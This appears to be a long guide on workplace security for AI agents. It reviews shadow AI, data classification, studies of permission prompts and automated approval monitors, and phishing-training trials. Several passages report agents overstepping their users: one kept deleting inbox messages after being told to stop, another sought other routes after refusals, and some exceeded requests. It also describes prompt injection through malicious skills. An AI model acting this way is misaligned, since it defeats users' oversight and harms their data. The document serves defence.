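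A supplier's free and business products often have different terms, so knowing which supplier the staff use is not enough. The administrator needs to know which licence they use, whether it lets the supplier train models on their prompts and files, how long the supplier keeps this data, and which other companies receive it. The administrator should find this out for every connected tool as well as the model.

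They can also go out of date. Participants in the Australian study complained that suppliers switched on AI features in software the organisation already used, sometimes mentioning it only in small print. One said that a supplier changed the underlying model whenever it wanted. Other participants were less worried, and argued that large suppliers would protect their reputations. A supplier with a good reputation is less likely to have a careless breach, but its contract may still let it train models on the customer's data. Someone should review the terms again when a product gains an AI feature, and keep the feature off until the review is done if the product allows it.

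### One spreadsheet, step by step

Data classification means labelling information by how much harm its disclosure would cause, and setting rules for who may see each class and where it may go. Many companies use four labels: public, internal, confidential and restricted.

In this invented example, Dana's colleague Marek works in customer support. He has a spreadsheet labelled "confidential" that lists the names, email addresses, order values and complaints of 212 customers whose orders arrived late. The company has approved its agent for confidential data, and has also connected the agent to a channel where the company posts service updates for the public. Marek wants to find out what caused the delays and tell customers.

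| Step | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marek gives the spreadsheet to the approved agent under his work account | Yes | He needs the data for his job, and the agent's approval covers it |
| The agent counts the causes and reports to Marek | Yes | Marek may already see everything in the report |
| The agent posts that report in the public channel | No | The report contains confidential data, and anyone can read the channel |
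| The agent drafts a short update without customer details, for Marek only | Yes | The draft stays inside the company |
| Marek posts the draft after the data's owner has cleared it as public | Yes | The text now has a label that fits the channel |
| Marek pastes the spreadsheet into his personal AI account to improve the wording | No | The company has not approved that account for any confidential data |

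The company approved the agent and the channel, but those approvals do not cover moving confidential data from one to the other. Marek might assume that they let the agent post whatever it produces. If he simply asked the agent to "find the causes and tell customers", it could reasonably take that as an instruction to post the report.

The agent's report is a new document with no label of its own, so it should keep the spreadsheet's label until someone with authority changes it. Removing the names may not be enough to make the report safe to publish. If it mentions a hospital in a small town that waited six weeks for an order, local readers will know which hospital it is.

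Labels protect data only if people apply them correctly and the software acts on them. An agent may not treat a label in a file's name as a restriction. Builders can add a rule that stops confidential files from going to public destinations, or disconnect the channel and let Marek post the update himself, which takes about a minute.

### Bans and approved alternatives

Companies can respond to shadow AI by blocking unapproved tools, providing approved ones, or doing both. Samsung chose a ban in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

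The best evidence for bans in the Australian study is the one organisation that reported observing no shadow AI, after blocking unapproved tools early and comprehensively. But it may have missed what people did on their phones, which a block on company computers does not reveal. Other participants pointed out that an employee can photograph the screen. They also feared that strict blocking would push people onto personal devices, where the organisation could neither see the use nor talk to staff about it.

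Surveys confirm that many people ignore bans. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admitted to secretly using banned AI tools. Bans may still reduce use, because some employees obey and others may use the banned tool less often than they would without the ban. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar companies with and without a ban, which none of these surveys did.

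The case for providing approved AI tools rests largely on the opinions of people who manage them. Several participants in the Australian study said that staff without a suitable tool would find one themselves, and that a common tool reduced shadow AI. They also reported that unapproved use continued after an approved tool became available, especially where that tool lacked features people wanted. A 2025 study of 48,000 people, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, found that 70% of employees who used AI for work used free public tools and 42% used tools their employer provided.

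When Microsoft asked British employees why they used unapproved tools, 41% said they were used to them from their personal lives, and 28% said their company provided no approved option. Providing an approved tool would address the second reason, but many of the other employees would still have to change a habit. Microsoft sells such tools, so it had no obvious motive to understate their effect.

Confidential data also leaks through approved tools. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, describes a survey of 400 security decision-makers at British and American companies. Among organisations that had suffered a data incident, 77% said an approved AI tool was involved, which does not mean that the tool caused the incident. BlackFog also has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells protection against data theft. Using an approved tool mainly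 solves the problems of supplier terms and missing logs, so data can still leak through badly shared folders or a report posted in the wrong channel.

On this evidence, a company should first provide a good approved tool and then block the riskiest services. Some of the Australian organisations followed this order. All of them blocked DeepSeek, following government advice, but most preferred to monitor other tools and talk to the people who used them. When staff asked for a particular model, one organisation showed them how to switch it on in the approved product. A company with highly sensitive data may still want a broad ban, but it will need an approved tool that people are willing to use.

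Staff must also feel able to report a mistake. In the study of 48,000 people, 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. If Dana expects punishment for uploading the supplier file to her own account, she will probably keep quiet, and the company will lose the chance to ask the AI supplier to delete the file or to warn Northway. Some of the literature that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues review proposes an amnesty, in which staff can disclose unapproved tools without penalty. The company would also learn from the amnesty which tools its staff prefer and what they use them for.

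## What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

A person often has a chance to stop an agent's harmful action, whether it comes from an attack or a mistake. Dana sees a permission prompt before her agent drafts a payment, and a developer may see one before a coding agent runs a command. A company that relies on these prompts assumes that the person will notice when something is wrong. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested that assumption, and in all of them people failed to stop many harmful actions.

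### How a permission prompt works

When the model produces a tool call, the harness checks whether its settings allow the action, block it or require approval. If the action needs approval, the harness pauses and shows the person the proposed action. If the person refuses, the harness passes the refusal to the model, which may try another way to finish the task.

Asking the agent to check first does not have the same effect, because the model may not comply. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop.

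A permission prompt can stop an attack or an accident, and the person who answers it knows what they asked the agent to do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common safeguard, reported by 63%, was requiring approval or warnings before risky actions.

But every approval prompt interrupts someone's work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways to reduce the interruptions. Developers can run the agent in a sandbox, which takes effort to maintain, or switch off all prompts, which is unsafe in most situations. They can also use auto mode, in which a separate model decides whether each risky action may run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks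 three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval.

### A dangerous command shown to 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest of these studies. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

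Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, which blocked 937 (89%). It also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that people had approved, while people blocked six that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
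| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both the people and auto mode, 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%) would not have run. Auto mode alone stopped 89.0%, so adding human approval would have raised the share by about 0.6 percentage points. Adding auto mode to human approval would have raised it from 13.6% to 89.6%.

People caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If people and auto mode had failed independently, people would have caught 13.6% of these commands, or about 16, so the commands that got past the software were probably also harder for people to recognise.

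People also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same, which suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late in a session. Still, they fit what security specialists call approval fatigue, in which people who answer many prompts stop reading them closely.

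### What the test can and cannot show

The testers' own data was not at risk, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. An employee working on live company systems might take more care. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the command was clearly dangerous, whereas a real attacker would try to make it look routine.

The testers in the study also had no training in what to look for, and nobody had told them that a dangerous command might appear. Training might therefore raise the 13.6% catch rate, but matching the software would take a more than sixfold increase that lasts through a long working day.

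Anthropic sells the product that did well. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions where an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

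Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

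Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. For example, he suggests, auto mode might miss a software package whose instructions, like those of many malicious skills, make the agent download a data-stealing program first. The download command looks routine, so a person asked to approve it would have little chance of spotting the theft either. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

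### Why people reject plans but approve prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in a thousand were dangerous. But approving does become a habit, because the right answer is nearly always yes.

Many users remove some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all prompts switched off.

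The same users behave very differently when the agent presents a plan for approval before it starts work, rejecting 39% of plans. This shows that they read the plans, but not that they catch 39% of dangerous ones, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. A plan comes once, at a natural pause, and describes the whole task, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. A prompt in the middle of the work may instead show a technical command whose purpose is hard to guess.

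The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed also step in mostly when the agent isn't doing what they asked. About 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% because it had changed more than they asked, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. People seem to be better at judging whether the agent is doing the right job than whether a particular step is safe. However, approving a plan does not protect against a hidden instruction the agent reads later, so the individual steps still need to be checked.

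### Careful people approve without looking too

Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review, including reading secret files and running destructive commands. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

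Code review misses many of these actions because they leave no trace in the code. An agent can read a password file and send its contents elsewhere while writing a flawless program. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have had trouble finding out about it afterwards.

Of the 147 developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. This does not show that learning about incidents makes people careless. Developers who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The link remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, but they could not adjust for workload or the type of task. Causation may also run the other way, since developers who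 approve actions in a hurry are more likely to have had an incident themselves. Others may pay less attention to approval prompts because they prefer to watch the agent and interrupt it.

To find out whether awareness changes behaviour, researchers would have to tell a random half of a group about incidents and then compare how both halves respond to approval prompts. Until someone does, a company has no good reason to think that a course of frightening stories will help employees make better approval decisions.

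*Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), helps explain how people respond to approval prompts. The researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Reading requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Checking more carefully when the agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
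| Checking more carefully when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |

Fewer than half of people say they read the requests carefully, and the true share is probably lower because they are describing their own habits. People read less carefully under deadlines. One interviewee with three hours left to deliver some work said they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

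Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to approve read-only actions. That preference makes sense for preventing damage to files, but it does little to prevent leaks, because hostile instructions and passwords both enter the agent's context when it reads. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, but they could do so unknowingly if a request to open a configuration file doesn't show that the file contains a key.

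An agent may also look for another way to proceed after a user refuses a request. One interviewee refused several requests until the agent stopped asking and continued differently. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Until products do, Dana can add a sentence when she refuses, such as "Do not contact the supplier by any route."

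### Rules that people set in advance

People who tire of approval prompts could instead decide once, before the agent starts, what to allow. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks the person had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

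One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the person. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Who decided | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts for unrequested actions that people approved |
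|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| A model, which referred some actions to the person | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| The person's own rules, then the person where the rule was "ask" | 35 | 40% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the group that set its own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than the group that approved each action. The gap between the rules group and the model group was less certain. The rules failed mainly because people avoided deciding. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them as prompts, and they approved two thirds of the prompts for unrequested actions. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

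No task in the simulated day required private information, so choosing "never" would have blocked both attempts to read it without disrupting any work. Only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants could not know in advance what the tasks would require, and "ask" must have seemed like the cautious choice.

In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the person, but nearly half ran anyway because the person approved them. A good automated check therefore loses much of its value if an employee can override it with one click.

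Not every approval was a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many would probably have welcomed the call. The money and messages in the experiment were imaginary. Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them. Because the experiment compared three complete designs, it cannot show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risky actions. All three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a company cannot judge its approval system by asking staff whether they feel in control.

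People asked to approve every action in Yan's experiment blocked 60%, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language and about things everyone understands. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so refusing never became unusual. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most, but a company can still show fewer prompts and write them in plain language.

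### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Some employees supervise an agent by watching it work in a browser. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this with 22 people and 16 websites. Each site had one dark pattern, a design that steers visitors into a choice they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. Each person completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

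Tang and colleagues write that people did better as supervisors on 14 of the 16 designs, but their detailed results show that supervisors did better on 10, tied at 100% on four and did worse on two. The largest gain was on the ticked boxes, where the share of people who avoided the trap rose from 33% to 80%.

Much of that improvement may have come from the agent. When Operator worked without a supervisor, it avoided the trap on 11 sites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. With supervisors, those five sites had the lowest avoidance rates, ranging from 25% to 82%.

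Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and ignored the rest of the page, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. If Dana's agent recommends one of three suppliers, she may likewise check that supplier's offer carefully and never look at the other two.

The figures for each site come from about 11 people, who watched recordings and signalled approval by letting the video play. A live agent might hold their attention better, and newer agents may handle these sites differently. The experiment is better evidence of how supervisors' attention narrows than of how often they fail.

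### Whether practice helps

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 programmers on finished work instead of permission prompts. A coding agent wrote six short programs for each of them. Two of these contained an error that the automatic tests did not catch. One program, for example, ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A programmer could expose the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should come to zero.

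In the first half of the session, the programmers found and fixed 27.8% of these errors. They then saw how their first three programs had done, and in the second half they fixed 51.4%. About 91% made some extra check in both halves, but in the second half more of their checks tested something that could go wrong. This is encouraging for training, but every participant received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the tasks.

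The improvement may also fade quickly. The programmers fixed 12 of 24 undetected errors that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is a hint at most, but an office agent gets far more than one task right between failures, which would give the improvement more time to fade.

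Programmers' confidence did not predict whether they succeeded. In 79% of the cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Beginners in the programming language fixed about 17% of the errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Knowing the subject seems to help more than knowing the tool, which is a reason to let Dana make decisions about invoices but not about shell commands.

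### Which approvals need a person

A trained employee cannot be the main safeguard when the agent asks for approval all day. People miss too much, they probably get worse as the prompts accumulate, and they do not notice that they are missing things. An employee can still be useful as the last check on a few decisions, if they know something the software doesn't and have time to use it. For Dana's company, the division might look like this:

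| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice and the matching order | Software allows it | Dana asked for it, and limits on access contain the harm |
| Send a password or key outside the company | Software always blocks it | No task of Dana's requires it |
| Run a technical command | An automated check, then an agent builder if the check blocks it | Dana cannot judge the command |
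| Begin a task with many steps | Dana, from a written plan | She knows what she meant |
| Draft a payment to a new bank account | Dana, after phoning the supplier on the number already on file | The call gives her information the agent lacks |
| Delete records or change a live system | The person responsible for that system | The action may be impossible to undo |

"Always block" should be used more often. If an action should never be approved, a prompt only gives someone the chance to approve it by mistake. Anthropic's auto mode now always blocks sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do so has to leave that mode or run the command personally. Administrators can add their own blocks, and they are better placed than Dana to set such rules, since most of Yan's participants left the decision for later.

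Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, as in the last row, because its software makes mistakes too. People caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in the study, but this kind of review is very different from clicking through prompts. The reviewer expects an important decision, knows the system and can spend ten minutes on it. Managers need to count that time as work, as Wu and colleagues advise, or the reviewer will rush like everyone else.

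Builders can make the remaining approval prompts easier to answer. A good prompt for Dana shows the supplier, the amount, the old and new account numbers, and whether anyone can reverse the payment. It should not recommend an answer. Dana should compare the prompt with what she asked the agent to do, check the detail that would do the most harm if it were wrong, and refuse if she cannot tell what the action does. Her manager should accept mistaken refusals as normal, because staff who get complaints about every delay will learn to approve.

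Administrators also need to know which prompts their staff still see. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its apps on individual and team plans. Enterprise organisations would follow later, after an email to their administrators. If a company's payment procedure depends on Dana seeing a prompt, an administrator has to check that the prompt still appears after each such change.

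## What trials of security training have found

Most of the good evidence on workplace security training concerns phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The software records every click, so researchers can compare trained and untrained employees during normal work. There seems to be no comparable trial of training for people who work with AI agents.

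### The UC San Diego Health trial

Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. Each of 19,789 employees received one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups for the whole trial. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a lesson, while in the fifth they saw only an error page that did not mention phishing.

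The lessons were either static pages or interactive exercises with questions. Each kind came in a generic version and a version based on the email the person had just clicked on.

| Group | Average click rate | Median time on the lesson | Lessons completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lesson | 13.8% | – | – |
| Static, generic | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Static, about the email | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
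| Interactive, generic | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| Interactive, about the email | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

These click rates give each of the ten emails equal weight. On average, the trained groups clicked less often than the untrained group by an absolute difference of 1.7 percentage points. Out of every 1,000 emails, untrained staff clicked on about 138 and trained staff on about 120. In relative terms, training lowered the odds of a click by 9.5%. UC San Diego's announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, rounds the difference to 2% without saying that it is absolute, so readers could easily think the effect was smaller than it was.

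The 1.7 points may also understate a lesson's effect on the people who see it, because the figure covers everyone assigned to training, including those who had not yet clicked and so had never seen a lesson. But a company runs such a programme for its whole staff, so this is the right figure for judging it.

The choice of email affected click rates far more than the training did. About 31% of recipients clicked on a fake email about a change to the vacation policy, with or without training, while fewer than 2% clicked on a fake Outlook password reset. By the eighth month, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails and then clicked on the eighth, so one good result is weak evidence that someone doesn't need training.

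The organisation also required every employee to take an annual security course, with videos and quizzes largely about phishing. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had completed the course and how often they clicked phishing links. Those who had finished it within the past month did about as well as those who were more than a year out of date.

The course was compulsory, so this part of the study had no untrained group and cannot rule out that the course gave everyone a small, permanent benefit. But earlier studies found that what people learn from such courses fades within one to five months. If the benefit of this course had faded in the same way, people who had taken it recently should have clicked less often than those who had taken it earlier, and they did not.

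More than half of the visits to the lessons that followed a click ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the lessons. They were no less likely to complete a repeat lesson than their first, so boredom with repetition does not explain the low completion rate. In a University of Chicago article about the trial, Ho suggests that employees treat security as secondary to their work.

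### Why people who finish lessons may differ

One result looks much better for training. Among people who received interactive lessons, those who completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who completed none. A company might conclude that it should require everyone to finish the lessons.

But people were randomly assigned only the lesson they saw, and could choose whether to finish it. Someone who answers every question in a security exercise on a busy day is probably more careful than average, and might have clicked less often even without the exercise. Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning that the two groups differ because of who is in them.

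Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the interactive lesson itself helped. If careful people were simply more likely both to finish lessons and to avoid phishing, people who finished a static lesson should also have done better, but they did not. However, finishing a static lesson only required clicking a button at the bottom of the page, while finishing an interactive one required answering all the questions, so the people who finished interactive lessons may have been more careful. Ho and colleagues accept that such selection could explain the result.

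A fairer test would require everyone to finish the training. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports a trial that came close to this at an American financial technology company. The trial randomly assigned employees to a video lecture with a quiz, the same lecture followed by interactive exercises, or no training until after the study. The training was compulsory, and about 89% of each trained group completed the study. Each of the 12,511 people who completed it then received one simulated phishing email within three months.

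Trained employees clicked on 10.5% of the emails and untrained employees on 9.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The click rate was 10.4% with interactive exercises and 10.6% with the lecture alone. People who choose to finish interactive lessons do better, but this advantage did not appear when nearly everyone had to finish them. This suggests that people who choose to finish are already less likely to click, although the lessons in this trial came before the test email instead of after a mistake.

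The trial is weaker evidence that training has no effect at all. Only 462 people were in the untrained group, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a reduction of about two points to an increase of more than three. That range includes a benefit as large as the one in San Diego. Trained people also did better relative to untrained people on difficult emails than on easy ones, but only some of the untrained group received a difficult email.

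Selection can also make training look worse than it is. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. People who had clicked on one email, and so had seen a lesson, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked. People who click once are more likely to click again anyway, perhaps because of their job or technical skill, so the gap does not show that the lesson doubled the risk.

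After adjusting for such lasting differences, Hydari and colleagues estimated that a click followed by a lesson raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study cannot separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click. Lessons that explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails largely removed the increase, while lessons that marked the warning signs in the email made it slightly larger. But each campaign used its own email and lesson, so differences between the emails may partly explain why the results varied by lesson.

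### Two earlier trials and the value of a reminder

An earlier trial had found that training did harm, which makes the San Diego result less surprising. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months, and each employee received eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees were randomly assigned to see a page of advice, with an optional video and quizzes, if they fell for one.

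The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times. The trained half also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake website, 27% more often (2,730 times against 2,155). This may be because some people thought the training page was a security product that had protected them, and so became less careful, but the study did not test this directly.

In the same trial, warnings worked much better. Two thirds of the employees saw either a short or a detailed warning above each simulated phishing email. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times, those with a short warning 1,427 times and those with a detailed one 1,289 times, so either warning cut clicks by roughly two thirds. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because the trial put warnings only on phishing emails. A real filter also flags some genuine emails, and people who see many false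 alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

A later trial, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), examined which part of the training helps. The researchers sent three simulated phishing emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. Some employees who fell for one saw a lesson. Others received an email that taught nothing about phishing but warned that another failure would lead to compulsory training. The results below cover people who fell for at least one email and had a later chance to improve.

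| What followed a mistake | People | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| A lesson | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| A warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The lesson helped, but the warning email, which taught nothing, worked about as well. The groups were small, and 7.9% of the first group is only ten people. Still, the researchers' interviews with 25 employees support the idea that the lesson helped mainly as a reminder. Most had closed it without reading it, and the few who had read it said they already knew the advice. They had fallen for the emails because they were busy or distracted.

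Compulsory training did not measurably improve results among people who had failed twice, and rewards for reporting phishing did not increase reports. Delaying the lesson worked as well as showing it immediately, so companies can avoid interrupting people at a bad moment. Six weeks is too short to show how long any of these benefits last. If the lesson acts as a reminder whose effect wears off, that would help explain why this trial found an improvement and the 15-month trial did not.

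### Why other studies report larger effects

*Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) reports much more favourable results. This meta-analysis combined the results of 69 studies and found an overall effect (Cohen's *d*) of 0.75. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

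The effect was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and other things that are supposed to lead to safer behaviour, but only 0.36 for behaviour itself. The plausible range for behaviour ran from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero. The San Diego result corresponds to about 0.06 by a standard conversion. The meta-analysis does not include that trial because its search for studies ended in August 2023, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*.

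Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once knowledge and behaviour are considered separately. People can answer questions about security training afterwards, but they use much less of what they learned when an email arrives in the middle of other work. The setting also matters, because volunteers in a laboratory may spend 15 minutes on a lesson that employees would close within seconds.

A small difference on a quiz can also produce an impressive effect size. *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait* (Okwata and Razzaque, 2026) compared lessons matched to people's personalities with an ordinary training video. The 74 participants answered four questions immediately after the training. The effect size was 0.62, but the difference was only about half a question. The researchers did not assign people at random, and because everyone received training, the study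 does not show how well training works compared with none.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent workplace result, based on measured behaviour. The researchers sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before returning to normal work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months.

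However, the study describes no untrained group, so it cannot show how much of the fall came from the training. The 31 emails varied in difficulty, with success rates from 0% to 36%, and the mix changed during the year. Staff also joined and left, and most were on holiday in July and August. At the San Diego click rates, a company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in June would see its click rate fall from 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

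Tóth and colleagues suggest that training works when it is compulsory, unlike the optional lessons in the 15-month trial. That is possible, but the two trials that compared compulsory training with an alternative found no clear benefit. The trials with random assignment and real work emails are the best guide to what a company should expect, and their results range from a small benefit to some harm.

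A typical company has too few employees to detect a small effect of training in its own click rates. With a single test email, it would need about 8,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference as small as the one in San Diego. Dana's employer, a mid-sized manufacturer, could detect only a large effect.

### Training about AI

*Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) is the most relevant trial on AI. It randomly assigned 151 American adults to either a three-minute lesson on thinking independently and checking AI-generated information, or a lesson on ordinary security topics such as passwords and backups. Both groups then answered the same 18 questions about situations such as AI-written phishing and urgent decisions based on AI output.

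The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of between one and two questions. The clearest gain was on questions about verifying information, where the first group scored 11 points higher. It scored only 4 points higher on recognising threats, which could be due to chance. These results fit the idea that people learn a checking routine more easily than they learn to spot a fake, but the evidence is one short quiz taken right after the lesson. Nobody in the trial supervised an agent, and the trial did not measure behaviour at work. The study in which programmers caught more of a coding agent's errors after feedback comes closer to testing supervision, but it had no comparison group.

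### What may carry over to AI agents

None of these studies tested training on the risks of AI agents, so any conclusion about it has to be inferred from them. The inference is least encouraging for prompt injection. People can inspect the sender and the link in a phishing email, but a manipulated agent may show its user nothing unusual, as in many of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues recorded. If training barely helps people recognise phishing emails, it will probably help even less with attacks they cannot see.

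Permission prompts do give the person something to check, but the phishing trials suggest that lack of attention is a bigger problem than lack of knowledge. People who approve a dangerous command in the middle of a long session may already know that such commands are dangerous. A course could teach Dana what a suspicious payment looks like and still not make her read the fiftieth prompt of the day as carefully as the first.

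Training seems more promising for deliberate choices. When Dana uploads a supplier file to her personal AI account, she can see the file and knows which account she is using. She also knows when she is installing a skill. She can follow a rule such as "ask for a review before you install a skill" without having to detect a deception.

She still has to know the rule, and training improves knowledge more reliably than it improves anything else. A short course could therefore help staff who don't know which data is sensitive, as managers described in the Australian interviews, but not staff who knowingly break the rules to save time.

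The success of reminders and warnings suggests that timing also matters. A message that appears when Dana tries to upload a confidential file to an unapproved service might influence her more than a course she took in March. The message would have to appear rarely, or she would learn to dismiss it, as people do with permission prompts.

Employee reporting may also help with AI agents, because it can protect a company even when most people miss the problem. In the 15-month trial, employees' reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes. At the financial technology company, half of the people who reported the simulated email did so within 21 minutes, though training did not significantly increase the number of reports. Employees could also report visible actions by an agent, such as adding a strange recipient, but their reports cannot replace technical monitoring.

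A company can test the more promising uses by staggering its training. It could give a random half of its departments a course on AI tools in January and the rest the same course in April. In February and March, it would compare how often staff in each half uploaded work files to personal AI accounts or installed skills without a review. A quiz at the end of the course would mainly measure whether people remembered the rules.

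## What each role should learn and practise

If training helps mainly with deliberate choices, a company can plan its course around the choices its staff have to make. Dana needs to know what to do when her agent takes an action she didn't ask for, but she doesn't need to know how an attacker hides text in an email.

### Twelve decisions

This table gives one decision for each role and threat.

| | Prompt injection | Supply-chain attack | Credential leakage | Data leakage |
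|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent user | Is this action part of the task I set, or should I stop the agent? | Do I need a review before I use this tool? | Has a secret appeared somewhere that I must report? | May this agent use this file? |
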